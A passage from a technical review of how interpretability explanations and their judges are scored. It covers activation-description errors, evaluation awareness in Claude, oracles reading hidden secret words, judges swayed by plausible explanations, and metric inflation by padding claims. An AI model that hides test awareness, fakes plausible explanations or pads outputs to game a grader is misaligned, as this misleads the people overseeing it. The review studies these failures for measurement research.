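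The evidence about evaluation awareness has similar limits. Anthropic reports that in an evaluation of destructive coding, NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test in 16% of cases, although Claude never said so. The rate was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld reply that the results would be the same if the activation merely registered artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark.

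Some claims have better support because researchers checked them by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand, and a graph of the features involved supported this.

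Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are hardest for hidden objectives and deception, where people most want to use NLAs. They suggest editing any claim about what an activation does and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as expected if the claim were true.

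Their argument holds for claims about how later layers use an activation, but they go too far in concluding that the score is completely insensitive to what a description says an activation does. An activation may contain a plan, such as a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", and a true statement of that plan can help rebuild the activation. A good score is therefore some evidence for the statement, but it can't rule out a false one that produces a similar reconstruction.

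### A richer target for reconstruction

Changing what the reconstructor has to predict might reduce the number of false claims. Lek and colleagues checked four released NLAs and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported by the source text or contradicted it. One source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names, including Kristopher Ellis.

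They then identified a kind of information that the standard score can't reward. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But the reconstructor must give a single answer, and left and right cancel out, just as all four directions do. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible average error is:

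2 − 2‖μ‖

Here μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. It is zero with or without the word "horizontal", so the error is 2 in both cases, even though adding the word halves the possibilities.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, the word "horizontal" in the description rules out up. The description now improves the prediction, so the verbalizer earns a reward. Training repeats this at many noise levels.

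| Target model | Training | Claims without support | Writing defects per description | Correct answers about the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

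The last column shows how often a separate model could answer questions about the source text from the description alone. Flow-NLA reduced false claims and writing defects while keeping the descriptions about as informative by this measure. In all three models, most claims still lacked support.

The reason for the improvement isn't clear. The example with four directions shows why the standard score leaves out some useful information, but not why it encourages false claims. Flow-NLA still rewards any text that helps predict the activation, true or not. Lek and colleagues also note that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

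### Activation oracles and their confidence

NLA descriptions don't indicate which of their claims are reliable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in descriptions of nearby tokens. Researchers have studied confidence more systematically in activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

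A researcher can ask an oracle a specific question, such as whether a model has a hidden goal, but the question can also prompt an answer that is only a guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks.

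*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether an oracle's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. It used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. An oracle saw only the model's activations and had to name the word, which was one of 20. Without the activations, its input would be the same for every word, so it could be right at most one time in 20. The known answers and this low baseline make the test cleaner than checking an NLA's claims about a text.

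They compared five measures of confidence on four oracles, with 6,000 answers for each combination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the range across the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
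|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The oracle's stated confidence was useless. In two examples where the secret word was "blue", the oracle gave one right answer and one wrong one, and stated 100% confidence in both. When the researchers sampled each answer 20 times, agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

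Scoring each of the 20 words worked best and also made the oracles more accurate. When an oracle answered freely, it often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password". Scoring the candidates found the right word for a third to a half of the questions the oracle got wrong in this way. The oracle had therefore extracted more information from the activations than its written answers showed.

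An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates. Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement or the probability of the written answer to decide which answers to check first. But agreement measures only consistency, so an oracle that repeats the same mistake will still look confident.

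## Can the judge and the reference answer be trusted?

Torrielli and colleagues could mark every answer from an activation oracle as right or wrong because they knew the secret word. The correct explanation of a real network's behaviour is rarely known. Researchers therefore build test cases whose answers they know, or take answers from published human analyses, and ask a judge (usually a language model) whether a new explanation matches. The resulting score is reliable only if the reference is correct and the judge compares the two accurately.

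### Functions with a known rule

In *FIND* (2023), Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues built over 2,000 small functions that imitate parts of networks. One returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. Another returns a number near 1 for words about road transport and near 0 for others. A language model agent chooses inputs, observes the outputs and describes the rule. For functions on numbers and strings, it also writes the rule as a program.

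Programs are easy to score, because the researchers can run them and compare the outputs. To score a written description, a judge model picks which of three examples fits it. One comes from the real function and two from other functions, so guessing is right a third of the time. On functions that manipulate strings, the GPT-4 agent's success rate was 23% when the researchers ran its programs and 82% when the judge scored its descriptions. Writing working code is an extra skill, which may explain part of the gap. But Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions can pass the judge's test even if they are vague or contain small mistakes.

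For example, GPT-4 described the road transport function as responding to ground transportation vehicles, although its own experiments had returned 0.98 for "bus" and only 0.13 for "train". The description is too broad, but a judge choosing between "bus" and two words from unrelated subjects would still pick the right one. Only an example such as "train" could expose the mistake. Even so, the three-way test detected small differences like this better than asking a model to grade how well two descriptions agree. The best agent of 2023 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

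### Networks with a known mechanism

FIND treats each function as a black box, so it can't test an account of a network's internal parts. Networks compiled from a program, like the tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues studied, allow such a test. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, makes networks of this kind. But compiled weights don't look like those of ordinary networks, so a later project, InterpBench, trained more realistic networks to follow the compiled circuits.

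*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 of these networks, with 163 parts in their circuits. One network, like Miller and colleagues' transformer, outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". An MLP marks whether each character is "x", and an attention head averages the marks. Given the circuit's parts, the agent has to choose one of five tags for each part, describe the part's role in a sentence and work out the network's task.

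A role description gets 2 points if it is correct, 1 if it has the main role right but includes false claims about the mechanism, and 0 if it is wrong. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each score it against the reference, and the lower score counts. Khan and colleagues chose this rule because they think crediting a false claim does more harm than undervaluing an incomplete description. Suppose an agent correctly writes that the MLP marks each "x" but adds that it also counts them. If one judge gives 2 points and the other gives 1, the description gets 1, which becomes 0.5 on the final scale of 0 to 1.

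A description with three false additions would score 0.5, the same as a description with one. An average of 0.5 could also mean either that half of the descriptions are entirely correct and half entirely wrong, or that every description contains a mistake.

The model judges agreed well with people. Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 68 role descriptions, the kappa between two people was 0.83, and the kappa between the model judges and the people was 0.76. For descriptions of the whole task, the figures were 0.96 and 0.80.

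The two models used as judges also ran agents in the study. Taking the lower of their two scores prevents a judge from inflating the results of its own agents, but not from marking down other models' agents. Khan and colleagues report that each judge's scores, taken separately, showed the same broad pattern.

| Model running the agent | Correct tags | Role description score | Tasks described correctly |
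|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. Three of the five tags apply only to MLPs and the other two only to attention heads. An agent that always chose the most common tag for each type of part would be right on 104 of the 163 parts (64%) without running any experiments. Qwen's agent scored only slightly higher.

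A correct task description doesn't show that an agent examined the mechanism either. On 31 of the tasks, Khan and colleagues compared their agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent that was free to choose its own procedure. Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 tasks, and in 4 it never loaded the network, relying on the example inputs and outputs. Each agent described 77% of the tasks correctly.

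Success on these small networks may not carry over to natural ones. Khan and colleagues also tried a ten-part circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. They worked out the reference roles through their own interventions. Human raters accepted eight of Claude's descriptions as fully correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's, although Gemini had the best role descriptions on the benchmark. Gemini often mistook signals that merely accompany the answer for causes of it.

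Experimenters can also get a reference by training a behaviour into an ordinary language model, as with the secret words and the hidden liking for chocolate in recipes. They know what they taught the model, but not how it stores or uses what it learned. They can therefore use this reference to confirm that the secret word is "blue", but not to confirm an account of which parts of the model produce the hints.

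### Published analyses as answer keys

For natural networks, circuits that people have already explained are the obvious references. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, collected six published analyses, including one of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 each circuit's parts and 20 prompts. The agent could inspect attention patterns, see which words an internal activation favoured and patch activations. It described each part, and Claude then grouped parts with similar roles. GPT-5, as the judge, matched each description to a role in the original paper.

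Haklay and colleagues measured how often the judge matched individual parts and groups of parts to the right role, and how closely the groups resembled the published ones. The agent appeared competitive with the human researchers. But a simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and wrote each description in one pass, did about as well. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per part and designed new prompts to test its own hypotheses, but the scores did not measure this work.

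The judge had to choose from a short list of published roles, and the list's length varied by circuit, which makes scores hard to compare across tasks. One circuit had two roles and another had seven, so a random choice would be right half the time for the first and one time in seven for the second.

The references were also open to dispute. One paper describes head 2.6 of Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported a less consistent pattern would lose marks for disagreeing with the reference. Haklay and colleagues found similar problems with several heads in a LLaMA 7B circuit for tracking which object is in which box.

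Memorisation is harder to detect. When asked directly, Claude listed the IOI circuit from memory, including layer and head numbers and the role of each group. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering it too. An ordinary transcript would not have revealed the problem, because during the experiments Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and its answers contained mistakes. Khan and colleagues excluded IOI from their benchmark because of memorisation. Claude could also guess much of the box-tracking mechanism without running an experiment, because only a few mechanisms are plausible for such a simple task.

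To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its evidence on the IOI task:

Evidence shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed while α was 0.7 or less and fell substantially above that. An agent working purely from memory would have done equally well at every noise level, so memory can't explain the whole score. The steady accuracy up to 0.7 could mean either that Claude was relying on memory or that it recovered the pattern from the 30% of the real signal that remained.

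### Grouping parts without a reference

Haklay and colleagues also tested a measure that needs neither a judge nor a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should barely affect the model. One set of weights in a head determines which tokens it attends to, and another determines what information it copies from them. The researchers swapped each set separately between every pair of heads and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved:

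Distance between two heads = ½ (change from swapping where they attend + change from swapping what they copy)

Each change is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. The silhouette score then measures whether heads are closer to their own group than to others. If a is a head's average distance to the rest of its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, then:

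Silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For example, if a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.2. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows averages over the heads in each circuit.

| Task and model | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
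| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking, LLaMA 7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, which suggests that the measure detects something real. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree more with the published ones. On the Pythia task, silhouette score and agreement were almost unrelated.

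The measure scores only the groups, so replacing every description with a false one would not change the score. Two heads that hardly affect the output will also look interchangeable, even if they do different things. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

### When a wrong answer comes with a good explanation

A judge can fail even when its task is clear. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The main test had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often mislead models, with 96 wrong proposed answers and 84 correct ones. For each answer, the researchers varied only the explanation beside it, which GPT-5.4 mini had written to support that answer.

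| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with ordinary explanations, the same drop as with arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, the same judge accepted 36% to 39% when an explanation was added.

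The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong (d′) from its threshold for accepting an answer (c):

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

W and R are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Calculated from the averages in the table, c falls from −0.46 to −0.84 with a plain justification, while d′ hardly changes, from 0.54 to 0.61. The judges became more willing to accept any answer without clearly becoming better or worse at telling right from wrong. Their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

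The effect depended on what the explanations said. Generic explanations with no specific content made judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter. The effect also varied by model. It averaged about 20 points in the eight open models, but two of the six commercial ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when shown explanations. Luna did show the effect on a separate set of questions. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but not in every model.

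The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to the judges in FIND or in Khan and colleagues' study. Those judges had a reference description or concrete examples to compare with, and did not have to interpret an image. A detection scorer only uses a label to sort excerpts, so it doesn't assess whether the label is convincing. The closer parallel is a judge that must assess a claim such as "the model suspects a test" without an independent record of what the activation contains.

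Even where a reference exists, a judge's agreement with people on typical outputs doesn't show how it handles well-written but false descriptions. Researchers can measure this by giving it descriptions they know to be false and counting how many it accepts. A lenient judge may leave the ranking of methods intact if their texts are equally persuasive, because it inflates all the scores together, but it could favour a method whose text is more convincing without being more accurate.

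### Running the test where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that researchers should run their whole pipeline on a system that can't contain the mechanism they are looking for. Such a test is a null control, and the right one depends on the claim being tested.

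| Control | What an equally good score would mean |
|---|---|
| Give a unit another unit's label | The label adds no information about this unit |
| Randomise the network's weights | Training did not produce what the score measures |
| Shuffle the activations or other evidence | The explainer did not need the evidence |
| Shuffle the correct answers before training a predictor | The predictor can fit answers that have no real pattern |

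To support a claim, a score has to beat the scores that the same pipeline gets on suitable controls, by more than those scores vary among themselves. If researchers run B controls, they can calculate a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the real case) / (B + 1)

Twenty controls are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, because if none matches the real score, p is 1/21, or 0.048.

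*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this to probes, which are simple predictors trained to read information from activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, did much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive. But no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for the same layer in 100 randomised copies of the network. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies. Guessing was too easy a baseline because much of the information was already in the words and remained after passing through random layers.

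The same problem affects the automated scores for sparse-autoencoder features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models.

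A further control used the trained model but replaced each word's usual input vector with fresh random noise every time the word appeared, so nothing consistent linked a word to its activations. This control scored close to chance. The fuzzing test can therefore detect when there is nothing to describe, but not whether the network has learned anything.

Earlier controls could not have revealed this. Paulo and colleagues tested randomly assigned labels, which showed only that a real label contains information about its feature. A good label for a feature in a random network also contains information about that feature.

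Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder learns when each feature should fire and which direction in the activations the feature represents. They froze one or the other at random values, or kept the directions close to random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, while normal ones scored 0.90. On a test of targeted edits to the model, the restricted ones scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. The restricted autoencoders were not fully random, because they could still learn in other ways, especially when the directions only had to stay close to their starting points. But because the scores are so similar, they are weak evidence that the normal autoencoders found the network's own features.

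Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. All four autoencoder designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Each design recovered mainly the most common features.

One reply is that a random network differs from a dead salmon in having some structure to describe. Each word enters with its own consistent vector, and random layers can preserve the differences between words. Heap and colleagues accept that an autoencoder may be faithfully describing this simple computation. In an untrained Pythia model, one feature fired on the word "papers", and its label correctly identified that word. The label's good score was therefore justified, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the model had learned something about papers.

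On this view, the useful result is the difference between the trained network and its random version. Heap and colleagues looked for such a difference by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread across different words. In random networks, features in both early and late layers mostly responded to one word or a few, and labels became less accurate as features responded to more words. In the trained network, features in later layers covered more words, and some responded to many different words yet still had accurate labels. Those features are better candidates for something the network learned, but the average score doesn't separate them from the single-word features that a random network also has.

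## How can adding implied claims raise an explanation's score?

Researchers often score a long explanation by splitting it into separate claims, checking each one and reporting the share they judge true, called claim precision. This average can hide which claims are true. Adding claims that the explanation already implies can raise the score without giving the reader any new information.

### Checking one claim at a time

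The method comes from research on factual errors in chatbots' answers. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models to write biographies. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and other annotators checked the statements against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues then automated both steps. The score for one text is:

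Claim precision = number of claims the source supports / total number of claims

ChatGPT's biographies averaged 34.7 claims and scored 58.3%.

Splitting a text into claims allows partial credit, which matters because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Some earlier methods gave a text no credit unless the source supported everything in it, so a biography with two-thirds of its claims supported would have scored zero, the same as one with only a tenth supported.

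Every claim has equal weight, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores what a text leaves out. They also assume that entries in the reference source don't overlap, but they don't assume this about the claims in the biography, which makes padding possible.

Researchers still use this approach. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the equal weights. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to score 11 models' answers to questions about British government services. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar method to check the claims in their activation descriptions.

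### A false claim with true consequences

Suppose a unit fires on texts about any of several Korean kings, and a researcher labels it "King Jungjong", after a 16th-century king. If we read the label as the claim that every text that makes the unit fire is about King Jungjong, the claim is false, so the label's claim precision is 0/1.

The false claim implies three true ones: that every such text is about Korean history, about history, and about past events. Adding them to the label raises its precision to 3/4. But anyone who believed the original label could already have inferred them, and the most specific claim is still false.

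Here the implied claims are broader than the original because they describe what all the activating texts have in common. Recall measures the same thing, so it favours labels that are too general. If the claim is instead that the unit fires on every text about a subject, the implied claims are narrower. "Fires on every text about Korean history" implies "fires on every text about King Jungjong", and the same for every other Korean king, so a researcher could pad that label with a list of names.

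### Why averages reward padding

If claim A implies claim B, then B is true whenever A is. It follows that:

P(A and B) = P(A)

P(B) ≥ P(A)

An explanation's expected claim precision is the average of its claims' probabilities, even if the claims depend on each other. If A implies B, adding B to an explanation that contains only A raises the expected score from P(A) to ½[P(A) + P(B)], unless the two claims are equally likely. The probability that the whole explanation is true stays at P(A).

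Suppose a judge is unsure about the four claims in the padded label and gives them the probabilities below. The last column shows how many bits each claim would take to state on its own.

| Every activating text is about | Probability of being true | Bits to state alone |
|---|---|---|
| King Jungjong | 0.30 | 12 |
| Korean history | 0.60 | 4 |
| History | 0.80 | 3 |
| Past events | 0.95 | 1 |
| Average of the four | 0.66 | 5 |
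| All four together | 0.30 | 12 |

The average rises from 0.30 to 0.66, but the joint probability stays at 0.30. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 0.14, which is too low because it treats each consequence as a separate risk of error, although none of them can be false if the first claim is true.

When an explanation already has several claims, adding an implied claim raises the average probability only if the new claim is more likely than the current average. But every claim implies something almost certain, so padding can always raise the average. For example, adding six certain claims to a single claim with a probability of 0.3 raises the average to (0.3 + 6)/7, or 0.9.

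The same mistake can inflate a simplicity score. The four claims in the table average 5 bits, so the padded label looks less than half as complex as the original, but a reader still needs 12 bits to learn its content. Adding the four lengths gives 20 bits, which is too high because the last three claims need no extra bits once the reader knows the first.

Fit scores can also count one observation several times. In the town hall network, setting the slash unit to zero on letter 1 lowers the score by 3 points. Suppose that before the experiment, a fall of any whole number of points from 0 to 7 seemed equally likely, so the result takes 3 bits to record. An explanation might claim that the score will fall by exactly 3 points, then add the implied claims that it will fall by 2 or 3 points and by no more than 3 points. The first claim narrows eight possibilities to one and explains 3 bits. The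 second leaves two possibilities and explains 2 bits, and the third leaves four and explains 1 bit. Crediting each claim separately gives 6 bits, twice what there was to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure of fit, P(x | E), avoids this because it scores the explanation as a whole.

### Inflating factual precision

The best evidence that padding raises scores comes from research on factual precision. *Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that obvious or repeated claims can inflate scores like FActScore. In the simplest case, a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by stating ten times that he is human.

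To test this on a larger scale, Jiang and colleagues trained models to write padded biographies. They wrote a few examples by hand, some full of obvious statements and others full of repetition, and had Mistral 7B generate more in each style. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model, on the results. The table compares ordinary FActScore with a version that uses their CORE filter.

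| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored far higher by stating the obvious than Mistral did with normal biographies. Repetition helped GPT-2 much less, probably because a model has to produce a correct fact before it can repeat it.

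CORE removes claims before anyone checks them. It gives each claim c a weight for how surprising it would be to someone who knows only a set H of trivial statements, such as "this person exists":

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

It then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. It also drops claims that the trivial statements imply, and limits the number of claims that the original text doesn't support. The final score is the share of the selected claims that are true.

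In the King Jungjong example, each claim implies the next, so CORE can keep only one. It keeps "King Jungjong", the most surprising claim, which is false, so the score returns to 0/1. If all claims had equal weight, the filter might instead keep one of the true, general claims, which would produce a perfect score.

The weights also prevent a model from hedging by listing every possibility. If it says that a coin landed both heads and tails, splitting this into two claims guarantees that one is true, for a score of 50%. CORE instead selects the combined claim, which has a very high weight because it is almost impossible, and the score falls to zero.

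Jiang and colleagues also tested whether padding could hide errors. They took normal biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and appended obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but they never outscored the originals when CORE was applied.

The filter can lower the scores of normal text too. On medical questions, with a different metric, it reduced the score for Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. The filter also depends on other models to judge which claims imply each other and which are surprising.

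### Splitting can create its own padding

These experiments used text designed to exploit the metric, but the splitting step can also produce implied claims from an ordinary sentence. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969. A splitter might produce that claim, the same claim without the year, the claim that he was the Command Module Pilot, and the claim that he was a pilot. If the sentence had given the wrong year, three of the four claims would still be true.

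The splitting method affects scores even when the text stays the same. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied several methods to the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models.

| How the text was split | Claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% |
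| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Prompt with examples split as finely as possible | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Grammatical parser, then rewriting by a model | 33.2 | 24.1% |

The parser's low score comes partly from its own errors, since the original sentences supported only 86% of the claims it produced. The other methods' scores are within 2.3 points of each other. Two of them gave the same score, although one produced more than twice as many claims. Finer splitting therefore raises the score only if the extra claims are more likely to be true than the rest.

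Wanner and colleagues judge methods for splitting sentences into claims mainly by the number of resulting claims that the original sentence supports. This rewards thoroughness, but it can also reward padding, because a sentence supports everything it implies.

Ordinary redundancy may have little effect on average. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, used CORE on the same collection of biographies, with the finest splitting method. CORE reduced the average number of claims per biography from 43.5 to 24.0, but the score fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%. The redundant claims were apparently about as accurate as the others.

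The effect was larger when a model added context to each sentence before splitting it. In one example, a sentence in a biography of Quentin Tarantino wrongly places him in 1930s cinema. The model rewrites that sentence to mention that he is an American filmmaker, so this true claim appears again in the list. Adding context first raised the average score to 44.6%, and CORE lowered it to 40.9%. Repetition therefore explains only part of the rise. Some claims may also be easier to verify with more context.

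### Saying more without saying what matters

An explanation can also include so much that it is bound to mention the right thing. A model that repeats the whole question in its explanation will always pass the test that checks whether the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the model's answer. Similarly, a researcher can enlarge a circuit until it passes a recovery test.

A later version of the test measures the correlation between whether an inserted word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Repeating the whole question no longer helps, because the model then mentions every word, whether it matters or not. But Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, showed that this score depends on how much detail the explanations contain and how often the inserted words matter. For a simplified version of the test, they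 derived the formula:

φ = √k (T − F) / √[(kT + F)(k(1 − T) + 1 − F)]

T is the share of answer-changing words that appear in the explanation, and F is the share of other words that appear in it. The ratio k is the number of answer-changing words divided by the number of other words.

Suppose a model can write concise or detailed explanations, with the values of T and F below. The last two columns show the correlation when half of the inserted words change the answer and when one in a hundred does.

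| Explanations | T | F | φ if half matter | φ if 1 in 100 matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Detailed | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The detailed explanations score higher in the first case and lower in the second, although the explanations are the same in both. When few words matter, mentioning irrelevant ones lowers the score more than missing relevant ones. In practice, inserted words rarely matter. On one dataset, they changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer only 1.4% of the time, and the model's concise explanations scored better on the correlation tests.

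Siegel and colleagues therefore propose F-AUROC. They ask a model for explanations at several levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plot T against F for each. They then calculate the area under the outer boundary of these points, including the corners for mentioning nothing and mentioning everything. A score of 0.5 means the explanations don't distinguish the words that matter from the rest, and 1 is perfect. The model in the table would score 0.74 however often the inserted words changed its answer. Repeating the whole question doesn't raise the score, because that corner is already included.

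Larger models scored better on this measure than smaller ones in the same family. But the score measures a model's ability to choose what to mention, so it can't identify padding in a single explanation. It also checks only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation. The inserted words are always adjectives and adverbs, and Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained on such a score might learn to list those without explaining anything.

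### Readers and judges who prefer more

People tend to give higher ratings to everyday explanations that mention more causes. This can be reasonable, since some events have many causes, but readers can also think extra wording fills a gap in an explanation when it doesn't.

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) tested the effect of added jargon in nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some participants read a circular explanation of why certain sweets give off light when crushed, which said only that crushing them can produce visible light. Others read a version with added jargon about colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves. Across the topics tested, jargon made circular explanations 0.68 points more satisfying on the rating scale. It had no clear effect on satisfaction with explanations that described every step between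 cause and effect, and it made those explanations harder to understand.

Participants rated circular explanations as having fewer gaps when the explanations contained jargon, even if the researchers had invented the words. They seemed to assume that the jargon filled the gaps. The effect shrank when participants had to answer a question that required the missing information, or to write an explanation themselves.

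Jargon isn't the same as an implied claim, but a similar preference could lead a reader or a judge to favour a padded explanation even if nobody calculates an average. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested language models for this kind of preference by having them compare short and long answers in two settings. The longer answer contained filler in one setting and was more complete in the other. Three of the five judges preferred the filler, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the answers without it, at −0.12. In the other setting, these four judges chose the more complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time, so a judge can reward padding even if it recognises useful content.

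### Does this apply to explanations of networks?

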